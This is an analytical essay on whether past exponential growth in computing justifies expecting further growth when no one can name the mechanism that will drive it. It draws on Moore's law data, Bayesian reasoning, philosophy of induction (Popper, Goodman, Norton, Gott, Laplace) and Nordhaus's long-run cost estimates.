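# Does Past Growth in Computing Justify Expecting More When No One Can Say How It Will Be Achieved?

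## The argument and how computing progress is measured

Forecasts of computing predict how fast, cheap or energy-efficient computers will become. Most start from a record of past growth. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, gave the interval as one year in 1965 and as about two years in 1975. Chip companies have since planned their research around the law, and people outside the industry have used it and similar, longer records to estimate what computers will do decades ahead.

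Engineers can usually say where the next few years of improvement will come from, but rarely where later improvement will come from. Some people conclude that growth will end when the known improvements run out. Others answer that engineers could never see far ahead, and growth continued anyway. Microsoft's *The end of Moore's law?* describes people who hold this second view as expecting the semiconductor industry to find a way "as it always has".

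### The argument in steps

The optimists' argument has three premises and a conclusion. A mechanism here means a specific source of improvement, such as a new method of printing circuits on silicon, a new chip design or a better algorithm for training AI systems.

1. Past gains in computing came from mechanisms that people had not foreseen.
2. Growth continued all the same.
3. Nobody can now name a mechanism that will carry growth beyond some date.
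4. Therefore nobody should expect growth to stop at that date.

The argument is that if people in 1975 or 1995 could not name the mechanisms behind the following decades' growth, and growth continued anyway, then the same ignorance today is weak evidence that growth is about to end. Moore's experience fits this pattern. He told the journalist Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, that he could never see more than the next couple of chip generations, after which some kind of wall seemed to stand in the way, "but those walls keep receding". Premise 3 therefore always held for him.

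The argument is older than computers. In 1830 the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay reviewed a book by the poet Robert Southey, who thought that England was heading for ruin. In the review, reprinted by the online library Econlib, Macaulay imagines the England of 1930 as richer and better fed, with machines "constructed on principles yet undiscovered" in every house. He declines to call this a prophecy, but points out that the Parliament of 1720 would have found a true description of 1830 no more credible than *Gulliver's Travels*, and that statesmen from 1640 onwards had each thought the public debt of their day would ruin the country. He admits that he cannot prove that people who think society has reached its turning point are wrong, but adds, "so said all who came before us, and with just as much apparent reason."

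Macaulay was arguing against people who expected decline. Sceptics about computing usually expect only that improvement will slow down, and a list of failed prophecies of ruin is weak evidence against that. Macaulay's own predictions were also better when he left the mechanism open. He predicted that all travellers in 1930 would go by steam, but by then petrol engines were common on British roads.

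The engineer Carver Mead, who popularised the phrase "Moore's law", made this argument about computing. He told Courtland, in *Q&A*, that whenever people believe they have exhausted a learning curve, a breakthrough comes. He said "there always is one", although nobody can tell beforehand what it will be and it never comes from where people were looking.

Yet in the same interview Mead gives some reason to doubt premise 1. He says he and his colleagues were surprised by how far silicon went with only the materials and techniques the industry was already using. Engineers only had to get better at shrinking transistors, the switches that carry out the calculation. On that account, people knew the mechanism for a long time but failed to foresee how far it would go. Premise 1 is a historical claim, and it may hold for some gains and fail for others.

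### A weak claim and a strong claim

It is easy to move from this conclusion to a stronger one. The weak claim is that failing to identify the next source of improvement is not a good reason to conclude that improvement will stop. The strong claim is that improvement will probably continue at its past rate, even though no one knows what will produce it.

The weak claim is that not knowing how growth will continue is a poor reason to expect it to stop. Someone who accepts this may still expect growth to stop for other reasons, such as a physical limit or a shortage of money. The claim therefore needs only modest support, and cases in which growth continued even though informed people could not name the next mechanism are enough to weaken the inference from ignorance to stagnation.

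The strong claim is a forecast of a specific rate of progress, and past surprises do not establish that rate. An unforeseen mechanism might arrive late or yield less than the one before it. A defender of the strong claim has to show that the rate held steady as one mechanism replaced another, and that whatever held it steady (research spending, the supply of engineers, the remaining distance to physical limits) will continue to do so.

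Moore accepted something close to the weak claim and rejected the strong one. In the interview where he spoke of receding walls, he told Courtland that "we won't have the rate of progress that we've had" in recent decades, because every technology eventually saturates. He thought nobody would get around the limits set by the size of atoms and the speed of light, and he expected Moore's law to die within a decade or so. These views are consistent, since a person can distrust every particular announcement of a wall and still think that progress gets harder.

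In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil defends the strong claim and goes further. He argues that a paradigm, his word for a broad method such as shrinking transistors, gives exponential growth until its potential is used up, and then another paradigm takes over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and the growth of computing to continue without it. He also offers a cause for this growth, which is that each generation of tools helps people build the next and success attracts more resources. Offering a cause helps the argument, because a record of past growth does not explain why its rate should persist. But the cause would have to operate with the right strength, and his own figures do not show a constant rate. He puts the doubling time of computer speed per unit of cost at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950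 and 1966, and one year by 2001. If those figures are right, a forecast made in 1950 by projecting the past rate forward would have been too low.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when each equal stretch of time multiplies it by the same factor. Linear growth, by contrast, adds the same amount each time. The doubling time, T, is the number of years in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. If the quantity starts at N₀, then after t years it has reached

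N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

A quantity that doubles every two years doubles five times in ten years, growing by a factor of 32. At that rate, the number of components on a chip would rise from one million to 32 million in a decade. Doubling every year gives ten doublings and a factor of 1,024, while doubling every four years gives two and a half doublings and a factor of about 5.7. Some sources report annual growth instead. For an annual growth rate r, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), so doubling every two years means growing about 41% a year.

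Small differences in doubling time therefore matter a great deal. If the doubling time of some quantity lengthens from two years to four, the quantity still improves, so the weak claim holds. But a forecast based on the strong claim would be nearly six times too high after ten years and 32 times too high after twenty.

### The quantities that can grow

Moore's law concerns the number of components per chip. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, Chris Mack, a specialist in printing circuits, explains that Moore meant the number at which each component costs least, not the largest possible number or the average. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one until defects ruin so many chips that the cost rises again. According to Mack, the number of components has doubled about every two years on processors and about every 18 months on memory chips.

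Clock speed is the number of cycles per second of the signal that keeps a processor's circuits in step. Single-processor speed is the rate at which one processor works through one sequence of instructions. It depends on clock speed and on how much work the processor does in each cycle. Both speeds fell below their earlier trends in the 2000s; Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) relays an account that dates this change to 2004. Chip makers turned to putting several processors on one chip, which speeds up only work that programmers can divide into parts that run at the same time.

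Operations per joule measures how much calculation a machine gets from a unit of energy. Manufacturers usually quote operations per second per watt, which is equivalent because a watt is one joule per second. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman estimates that this measure doubles about every two years for the leading chips used in AI.

Price-performance is the computation obtained per unit of money, usually measured in operations per second per dollar. Kurzweil prefers it to transistor counts because it reflects invention at every level, from the circuit to the design of the whole machine. It also reflects demand, competition and profit margins, because these affect prices. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that the price-performance of AI chips grew about 49% a year between early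 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. This estimate is corrected for inflation and weights each chip by its share of spending. It covers only twelve quarters, which is a short period from which to project a decade of growth.

The total amount of computing differs from these measures of efficiency because it also rises when buyers spend more, even if no chip improves. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year while the total sold grows 2.5-fold, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold, so projecting the total into the future partly means forecasting budgets.

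The remaining measures concern software. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed result because of better methods. If the best method of one year needs 100 units of computation to reach a certain accuracy in recognising images, and the best method two years later needs 25, algorithmic progress is fourfold. In practice, this gain is hard to separate from others. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an analysis of what it costs to run AI models on standard tests, reports that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models. It attributes the fall to market forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms, so only part of the fall is algorithmic progress.

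Effective compute combines hardware and software progress by multiplying physical computation by the gain from better algorithms. If a laboratory has 32 times as much physical computation as before and its algorithms need a quarter as much for the same result, its effective compute has risen 128-fold. Two trends that each double every two years combine into one that doubles every year. This multiplication assumes that an algorithmic gain measured on one task holds for the tasks the forecaster cares about.

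### Why a claim about "computing" needs a quantity

These quantities grow at such different rates that a claim about the future of "computing" can't be tested until its author chooses one. The rates differ even within one company's products. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured the data centre chips sold from the mid-2000s to 2025 by Nvidia, the dominant supplier for AI. The number of bits in the table is the precision of the arithmetic. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits, while much AI work can use 16. The last column is calculated from the doubling times.

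| Quantity, Nvidia data-centre chips | Doubling time in years | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.43 | 127 |
| 32-bit operations per second | 1.67 | 63 |
| 64-bit operations per second | 2.05 to 3.79 | 29 to 6 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | about 8 |
| Release price | 5.03 | 4 |
| Power consumption | 15 | 1.6 |

An AI developer and a climate modeller who bought the same chips over the same years could correctly report different rates of improvement, because their workloads differ. Chip prices and power use also rose, so performance per dollar and per watt grew more slowly than performance.

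Estimates can differ even when they measure the same quantity. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds growth of 36% a year for 16-bit operations, whereas the doubling time of 1.43 years implies about 62%. Rahman treats the circuits that Nvidia and others added specially for AI arithmetic as an improvement on top of the trend, while Del Sozzo and colleagues include them in the trend and cover only one maker's data-centre chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues also criticise a popular estimate, named Huang's law after Nvidia's chief executive, for comparing 16-bit arithmetic on older chips with 4-bit arithmetic on newer ones. That comparison nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and they think it implausible that such reductions in precision could continue.

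The choice of quantity also determines whether premise 2 of the numbered argument is true. It was true of components per chip for decades, because growth continued, but it is false of clock speed after the early 2000s, so the argument cannot show that clock speed will start rising again. A forecaster who switches to another quantity whenever a trend fails can avoid ever being wrong. In 2015, Mack thought that transistors might soon stop getting cheaper but that Moore's law was not over, because its meaning would change again, to combining sensors and other functions on one chip. That may well describe what engineers would do next, but it is no longer a prediction about the cost or number of components. An example of a prediction that could fail is "The best data-centre chip on sale will double its 16-bit operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar at least every two years until 2035."

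## What ignorance of future mechanisms does and does not show

The weak claim concerns how far confidence in future growth should fall when nobody can name the next source of growth. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. It multiplies the odds a person gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that growth will continue for some stated period, and the evidence is that nobody can identify a mechanism that could sustain it.

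odds after = odds before × P(no mechanism visible, given growth continues) / P(no mechanism visible, given growth stops)

### How far a missing mechanism should lower confidence

Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of 0.70 that growth will continue for the period, or odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. Suppose also that successful mechanisms in this technology usually appear late, so that even if growth will continue, there is an 80% chance that nobody can name the mechanism yet. If growth will stop, the chance is 95%, because people occasionally see a promising candidate that later fails. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. If nobody can name a mechanism, then, the odds fall to 1.96 and the probability to 0.66, a drop of four percentage points.

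Now suppose that successors in this technology are normally visible years ahead, so there is only a 20% chance of seeing none if growth is going to continue. The ratio becomes 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. The odds of continued growth fall to 0.49 and the probability to 0.33, so a forecaster who expected growth should now expect it to stop.

| | Mechanisms usually appear late | Mechanisms usually visible early |
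|---|---|---|
| P(none visible, given growth continues) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| P(none visible, given growth stops) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Starting probability of growth | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Probability if no mechanism is visible | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Probability if a mechanism is visible | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The weak claim therefore holds where successful mechanisms usually appear late, and weakens where people can normally identify them in advance. But a missing mechanism doesn't raise the probability of growth in either column. It could do so only if promising mechanisms were more common before growth stopped than before it continued, which would be strange. The optimists' argument can defend confidence in growth that someone already has, but it can't supply a reason for that confidence. Nearly all of the 0.66 comes from the forecaster's starting probability of 0.70, which has to be justified separately.

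The likelihoods need evidence too. To support the 0.80, one would go through the mechanisms that did sustain growth and ask whether informed people could have named each one at the relevant date. To support the 0.95, one would look at technologies that stalled, which histories of computing tend to leave out, and ask what candidates people had in view just before the stall. If people had seen a promising candidate in 15% of stalled fields instead of 5%, the 0.95 would become 0.85, a missing mechanism would be almost no evidence, and the probability would fall only to 0.69.

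The standard for calling a mechanism visible also has to be the same for the past and the present. If a historian counts a laboratory demonstration from the 1980s, while a sceptic today counts only machines that are ready for the factory, the present will seem to have fewer visible mechanisms just because the sceptic's standard is stricter.

### Lead time and the distance of the forecast

Lead time is the number of years between a mechanism's first demonstration and its use in production. If continued growth requires a new mechanism in 8 years and its lead time is 15 years, somebody must already have demonstrated it. If growth requires the mechanism in 25 years, the first demonstration may be 10 years away. So the chance of seeing no mechanism today, given that growth continues, is roughly the share of successful mechanisms with lead times shorter than the forecast period.

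Take an invented technology whose five past mechanisms had lead times of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. For a mechanism needed in eight years, four of the five would already be on show, which gives the figure of 0.20 used above. For one needed in 25 years, only the slowest would be, which gives 0.80. With the same starting probability, the same ignorance about the same technology leaves the probability of growth at 0.33 for the near date and 0.66 for the far one. (In practice the starting probability would usually be lower for the far date, since more can go wrong.)

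Not knowing what mechanism will drive future growth is normal for distant dates and shows little, though forecasts for those dates are also the hardest to check. It is a serious warning for near dates in an industry with long lead times. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits with light of very short wavelength, took more than thirty years to go from first demonstrations to mass production, so anyone relying on an equally slow mechanism for the next decade should be able to point to it now. A missing algorithm is weaker evidence against growth, because a new algorithm needs no factory and can come into use within months of its discovery.

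Moore's remark that he could never see more than a couple of chip generations ahead fits this account. It suggests that even while growth continued, the industry normally did not know how it would make progress beyond about four years, so the same ignorance today is little evidence that growth will stop. But if engineers could not see how to achieve even the next two generations, Moore's experience would not be reassuring, because he did not describe that situation.

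### From continued growth to a rate of growth

So far "growth continues" has covered every rate above zero, which is enough for the weak claim. The strong claim requires separating growth at the past rate from slower growth. Suppose the forecaster splits the 0.70 evenly, with 0.35 for each, and leaves 0.30 for a stop. If nobody can name the mechanism in 80% of cases at either rate, the updated probabilities are 0.33 for the past rate, 0.33 for slower growth and 0.34 for a stop. Growth of some kind is still probable, at 0.66, but growth at the past rate is not.

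Ignorance of the mechanism may also be stronger evidence against growth at the past rate than against growth of any kind. Suppose the chance that no one can identify a mechanism in advance is 70% if growth will continue at the past rate and 90% if it will be slower. The probability of some growth is again 0.66, but the probability of growth at the past rate is only 0.29. These numbers are made up, but they show that a person can accept everything the optimists say about receding limits and still think the strong claim is more likely false than true.

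Growth can slow even if the next mechanism works, because it may arrive late. Suppose a quantity has doubled every two years, but its old mechanism runs out today and the new one will not be ready for five years. If growth stops until then and resumes at the old rate, the quantity will have grown 181-fold after twenty years instead of 1,024-fold, with an average doubling time of 2.7 years. A forecast at the past rate would be nearly six times too high, even though the optimists were right that an unforeseen mechanism would turn up.

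### Unforeseen inventions and unforeseen obstacles

Several philosophers have asked what people can conclude when they know they have not considered every possibility. Kyle Stanford's work on this is closest to the optimists' argument. Stanford criticises eliminative inference, which Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. Such an inference is reliable only if the list of competitors includes all the likely ones, and Stanford argues that in fundamental science it usually has not. As Brigandt (2007) summarises the argument, scientists repeatedly adopted theories without thinking of genuine alternatives that their evidence supported equally well, and later scientists proposed and accepted those alternatives. Stanford concludes that today's theories probably have such rivals too.

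A sceptic might list the candidate successors to today's chips, find a fault in each and conclude that growth will stop. This is an eliminative inference. If past lists left out the mechanisms that later succeeded, the sceptic has good reason to distrust the present list. Stanford's argument supports this weak claim well.

However, a record of overlooked theories is a poor guide to the number of overlooked mechanisms, because a theory only has to fit the evidence, while a mechanism has to obey the laws of physics, work in a factory, cost little enough for people to buy the product, and arrive before the old one stops producing gains. Some arguments for a limit also don't depend on listing the known mechanisms. Moore, for example, pointed to the speed of light, which limits any machine that sends signals, including machines nobody has thought of.

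Scholars also disagree about whether modern scientific communities are better than earlier ones at finding alternatives. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that they are worse, because professional careers, peer review and large, expensive projects discourage unorthodox theories. The answer affects the likelihood ratio for computing. If thousands of engineers now search the possibilities more thoroughly than anyone did in 1975, a search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against further growth than it was then. If they mostly refine what their employers already make, they may be overlooking as much as ever. Stanford's conclusion may not apply to chip firms, since it concerns theories rather than products and the firms have a commercial motive to look further.

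Optimists make eliminative inferences too. Some argue that growth will continue because engineers have overcome every obstacle so far and the known ones look manageable. This assumes that the list of known obstacles is complete, but people overlook obstacles as well as inventions. For years, processor makers could project ever higher clock speeds, and then clock speed fell below its trend. A forecaster who allows for unknown inventions must also allow for unknown obstacles, and the optimists' argument doesn't show that the inventions will outweigh the obstacles.

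Karl Popper's argument about prediction leads to the same result. He directed it at historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which one can foretell the future. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's own summary in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
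3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the historicists' aim is misguided.

The reason for the second step is roughly that someone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper says he can prove that no human or machine can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

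McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the trend in population and the supply of resources. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food. Optimists favour examples like this, but if we can't know future discoveries, we can't promise them either. We can't know that researchers will find a new way to keep chips improving, or that they will find it in time. We also can't know which promising materials will turn out to have a fatal flaw.

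Popper's argument does not seem to rule out all forecasts of growth. As McDonough notes, Popper allowed economists to predict that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". The third step also does not follow from the second, because a person who cannot predict which invention will come may still be able to predict its effect, if many different inventions would have much the same effect. An insurer predicts the number of deaths next year without knowing who will die. If there are many independent routes to cheaper computation, and researchers pursue them all, the overall rate of growth could be steady even though each invention came as a surprise. If there are only one or two routes, a single failure changes the rate. So the strong claim needs evidence that there are many routes, which Popper's argument does not provide.

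### Which patterns can carry a forecast

Popper also had a more specific objection to projecting trends. In the passages that appear in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, he distinguishes a law, which holds everywhere, from a trend, which lasts only as long as certain conditions do. His example is Marx's trend towards an accumulation of means of production, such as factories and machines, which nobody should expect to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. To find out what a trend depends on, one has to imagine circumstances in which it would disappear. Popper complained that believers in a trend accuse other people of failing to imagine change, but cannot themselves imagine a change in the conditions that produce the trend.

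Some defenders of the strong claim accuse sceptics of failing to imagine new inventions, but they may themselves have failed to imagine that research budgets could stop growing, buyers could stop paying for faster machines, or engineers could become scarce. Each of these could slow growth without a physical limit, even while researchers still had plenty of ideas.

Popper went further and held that observing a single historical process can't reveal its future, just as watching one caterpillar can't show that it will become a butterfly. This is too strict for computing, because other technologies have also grown, stalled and changed mechanism. Their histories can help us judge what computing will do, as having watched many caterpillars would help us predict what the next one will do.

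In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman raised a problem that remains even when observations are plentiful. He called an object "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colors for emeralds first examined from that date on. So an unbroken record does not settle which pattern to project.

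There are grue-like descriptions of computing, such as "doubles every two years until 2030 and every ten years after that", which fits past data exactly as well as "doubles every two years". This may look like a trick, but a familiar curve raises the same problem. In logistic growth, a quantity rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting value:

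| Doublings expected from the exponential | Exponential growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 1,023-fold |
| 20 | about 1.05 million-fold | about 510,000-fold |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion-fold | just under 1 million-fold |

After ten doublings the curves differ by 0.1 per cent, which is far less than the error in most measurements of computing. A forecaster who has data only from those ten doublings can't tell the curves apart, although one implies a thousand times as much growth as the other by the thirtieth doubling.

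Goodman's solution, entrenchment, was that people should prefer to project terms that they and others have often projected before, such as "green" rather than "grue". *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution fails, just as Goodman had shown that earlier attempts by others did. Even if it works, it can exclude the contrived pattern that changes in 2030 but not the one with a ceiling, because both exponential and logistic curves have long been used to forecast technology.

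In *A Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton argues that no general form of inference from past cases is reliable everywhere, and that a good inference depends on facts about its particular subject. He compares two inferences of the same form. We can infer that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C from the fact that some do, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. But if some samples of wax melt at 91°C, we can't infer that all wax does, even after testing more samples of the same wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

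On this view, a forecaster who cites sixty years of growth in computing as evidence for another decade has to name the fact that connects the past with the future and check that it still holds. The length of the record is not enough. For example, engineers knew that transistors would keep working at smaller sizes, which supported forecasts of more components per chip, but that fact stops supporting them when transistors stop shrinking. The strong claim needs a fact that still holds after the mechanism changes. Candidates include rising research spending and firms' habit of planning around a shared target.

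A forecast can affect whether it comes true. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn about the weaknesses he described and prevent the revolution he predicted. Moore's forecast instead helped to produce the result, because chip companies adopted it as a shared target and tried to meet it. This may help explain why growth was so regular. But planning can only hold a rate steady while firms can meet the plan, so it gives little assurance about growth after the last mechanism that anyone can plan for.

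A well-known difficulty for Norton's theory is that people need to know the fact that licenses an induction, and knowing it usually takes another induction with its own licensing fact. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton accepts that this is something like a regress and that he has to answer it. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, discusses another objection, by Richard Dawid, who argues that some inductions seem reasonable even where no local fact could justify them, and suggests a small role for "raw induction" in such cases. Neither objection justifies simply extrapolating past growth in computing. Every theory of induction faces the regress to some extent, and forecasters of computing don't need raw induction because they have plenty of local facts, including costs, budgets, physical limits and lead times.

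### Forecasts from duration alone

Still, it is useful to know what one could say if duration were the only information. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for this in *Nature* in 1993. He assumes that an observer comes upon a thing at a random moment of its life. If the thing has lasted T years so far and will last L years in all, the fraction T/L is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The thing will last more than t further years if L is greater than T + t, which is the same as T/L being smaller than T/(T + t). The probability of that is

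P(at least t more years) = T/(T + t)

Moore's law dates from 1965, so in 2026 it is 61 years old. By Gott's method, the probability that it lasts another ten years is 61/71, or about 0.86. For another 30 years it is 0.67, and for another 61 it is 0.5. Gott liked to illustrate the method with the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. The method gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting at least another two years and eight months but no more than another 24 years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

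Pierre-Simon Laplace's much older rule of succession applies to repeated trials. It assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that every value of this chance is equally likely before the first trial. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If all n trials have succeeded, the probability that the next m all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If each of the 61 years counts as a success, the chance of growth next year is 62/63, or 0.98, and the chance of growth in all of the next ten years is 62/72, or 0.86.

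This matches Gott's figure because the two rules are nearly the same for an unbroken record. Dividing each year into k trials turns Laplace's formula into (kT + 1)/(kT + kt + 1), which approaches Gott's T/(T + t) as k grows. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

Both give an answer only after someone has decided what the trend is and when it began. The same formula gives very different results for different records of computing progress:

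| Starting point | Years until 2026 | Gott's probability of ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's record of speed per unit of cost, 1910 | 116 | 0.92 |
| Moore's first statement of his law, 1965 | 61 | 0.86 |
| Moore's two-year interval, 1975 | 51 | 0.84 |
| Epoch AI's series on the price-performance of AI chips, 2023 | 3 | 0.23 |

The lowest figure is unfairly low, because AI chips were already improving before the data series began. But that objection relies on knowledge of how chips developed, which the rule leaves out. One could similarly object to the 1910 start, because Kurzweil's record combines mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and transistors. The doubling time also shortened over that record, so a trend defined as growth at one constant rate would have to start later.

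Laplace's rule also has the weakness of ignoring the order of successes and failures. Suppose we score clock speed by decade, counting the three decades of rapid growth up to 2005 as successes and the two decades after that as failures. The rule gives a chance of 4/7, or 0.57, that clock speed will grow rapidly in the next decade. It would give the same chance if the failures had come first, even though three recent decades of rapid growth would be a much more encouraging sign.

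Gott's assumption that we are observing at a random moment is also doubtful for Moore's law, because people most often ask how long the trend will last when engineers report trouble. Laplace seems to have understood the more general problem that such calculations leave out what we know about causes. He used 5,000 years of recorded sunrises to calculate the chance of another, then added that a person who understood what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident. For computing, knowledge of the causes could raise or lower the estimate.

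### Inside and outside views

Psychologists who study forecasting call reasoning from causes the inside view and reasoning from records the outside view. Forecasters using the inside view consider the details of the case, such as the plan, the obstacles and the next steps, while those using the outside view look at how a reference class of similar cases turned out. Daniel Kahneman's standard example is a team he belonged to that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

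Sceptics about further growth in computing usually take the inside view ("none of the known methods will work after 2035") and optimists the outside view ("people have said so before, and growth went on"). Kahneman's story seems to support the optimists, but it comes from a setting with many similar cases. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether the growth of a technology is such a setting.

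Hanson took an outside view of very large technological changes by looking at the history of economic growth. He saw a few long periods of fairly steady growth, with sudden, large accelerations at the start of farming and of industry. He argued that if the next transition resembled these, the world economy might come to double in weeks or months instead of about fifteen years. His forecast shows that taking an outside view does not always mean projecting the past rate onward. It would if the reference class were single years, but Hanson used whole eras and so projected a change in the rate.

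Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works for cases with the same causes, such as students predicting when they will finish their homework. He did not think that farming, industry and machine intelligence had enough in common to form such a class. For something really new he preferred a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes but drawing only rough conclusions, without dates. He had applied this kind of reasoning to Moore's law in a 1996 essay, which asks what happens to a two-year doubling time once AIs running on those same computers do the research. He expected progress to speed up, because the steady rate had depended on human researchers working at a steady speed. This is close to what Popper said about trends, and the same reasoning applies to conditions whose loss would slow growth.

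Hanson answered that causal stories are too easy to invent. He argued that people should first test an idea on nearby cases, where they have plenty of data, and apply it to distant questions only if it does well there. It is fair to ask this of anyone who uses an engineering argument to predict the end of Moore's law, since many such arguments were wrong. The same test is fair for Kurzweil, because his account of one paradigm replacing another covers every future transition.

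Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a record is a good guide when the cases are alike, but disagreed about how alike they have to be. For computing, the main question is whether a new change of mechanism would be similar enough to past ones. The best reference class would be technologies whose known mechanism was running out when no replacement was yet visible. One would then count how many kept growing, and how fast. A class that includes only components per chip has very few members, all chosen because growth continued. A wider class would include clock speed and the cruising speed of airliners, which has hardly changed since the 1960s. Statistical tests across many technologies can make this choice less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide which technologies are similar.

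Forecasters can also combine the two views. Bayes' rule requires both the record of past lead times, which belongs to the outside view, and knowledge of what is now in the laboratories, which belongs to the inside view. If the starting probability is Gott's 0.86 instead of 0.70, a missing mechanism lowers it to 0.84 where mechanisms usually appear late and to 0.56 where they are normally visible early. Growth over the next ten years is then still more likely than not in both cases, but the 0.56 would fall below a half if Gott's rule had started from a record of about 47 years or less.

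## Long records of computing performance: which continued and which broke

The strong claim is true only if the growth rate held steady while one mechanism replaced another. Long records of performance can be used to check whether it did. One of the most careful is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007). He estimated the speed and cost of 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and compared them with arithmetic done by hand.

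### Putting a clerk and a computer on one scale

Nordhaus included the devices for which he could find at least a basic price and performance. Computers built after 1945 were fairly easy to include, because the US Army and several researchers had recorded their characteristics in detail. For the years before 1940, he had to rely on historical sources. These gave him 32 technologies, but he considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of an early machine's performance could differ by a factor of three.

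His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Almost all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add, so he rated them by how fast they did it and assumed that people multiplied by adding repeatedly. For later machines he used measures that cover more of what a computer does. One is a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which word length is the number of binary digits that the machine handles at once:

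power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The numerator is an estimate of how much information the machine delivers in one operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For recent computers he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that are run and timed. The SPEC benchmark, for example, includes a chess program, a compiler and a simulation of how pollution spreads.

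Joining several measures into one long chain could introduce an error that grows with every link. To check, Nordhaus and a colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer doing 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds, and a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds. By Moravec's formula, those times made the computer 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion by the chained index. A gap of 15% is negligible in a comparison this large, so the chain seems sound for simple arithmetic.

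The choice of benchmark matters more over short periods. Two benchmarks run on the same 30 personal computers in 1998 and 1999 gave improvement rates of 24% and 38% a year. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew 52% a year on one benchmark and 62% on the chained index, a difference of about 2.7-fold over the decade. (These are logarithmic rates, which are lower than ordinary percentages when growth is fast.) There is also a bias in the other direction. A price index for today's tasks would have fallen even faster than one for addition, because no clerk could have simulated the weather in a useful time.

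### Growth since 1850, at changing rates

Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Very little of the fall came before the 1940s. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk, and in a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five. A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, although it could not clearly separate that year from the years around it.

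Growth was fast in every decade after the break, but the rate varied widely. The doubling times and ten-year gains in this table are calculated from his estimates.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic rate) | Doubling time of computation per dollar, in years | Gain at that rate over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 | 91-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 | 38-fold |
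| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 | 440-fold |

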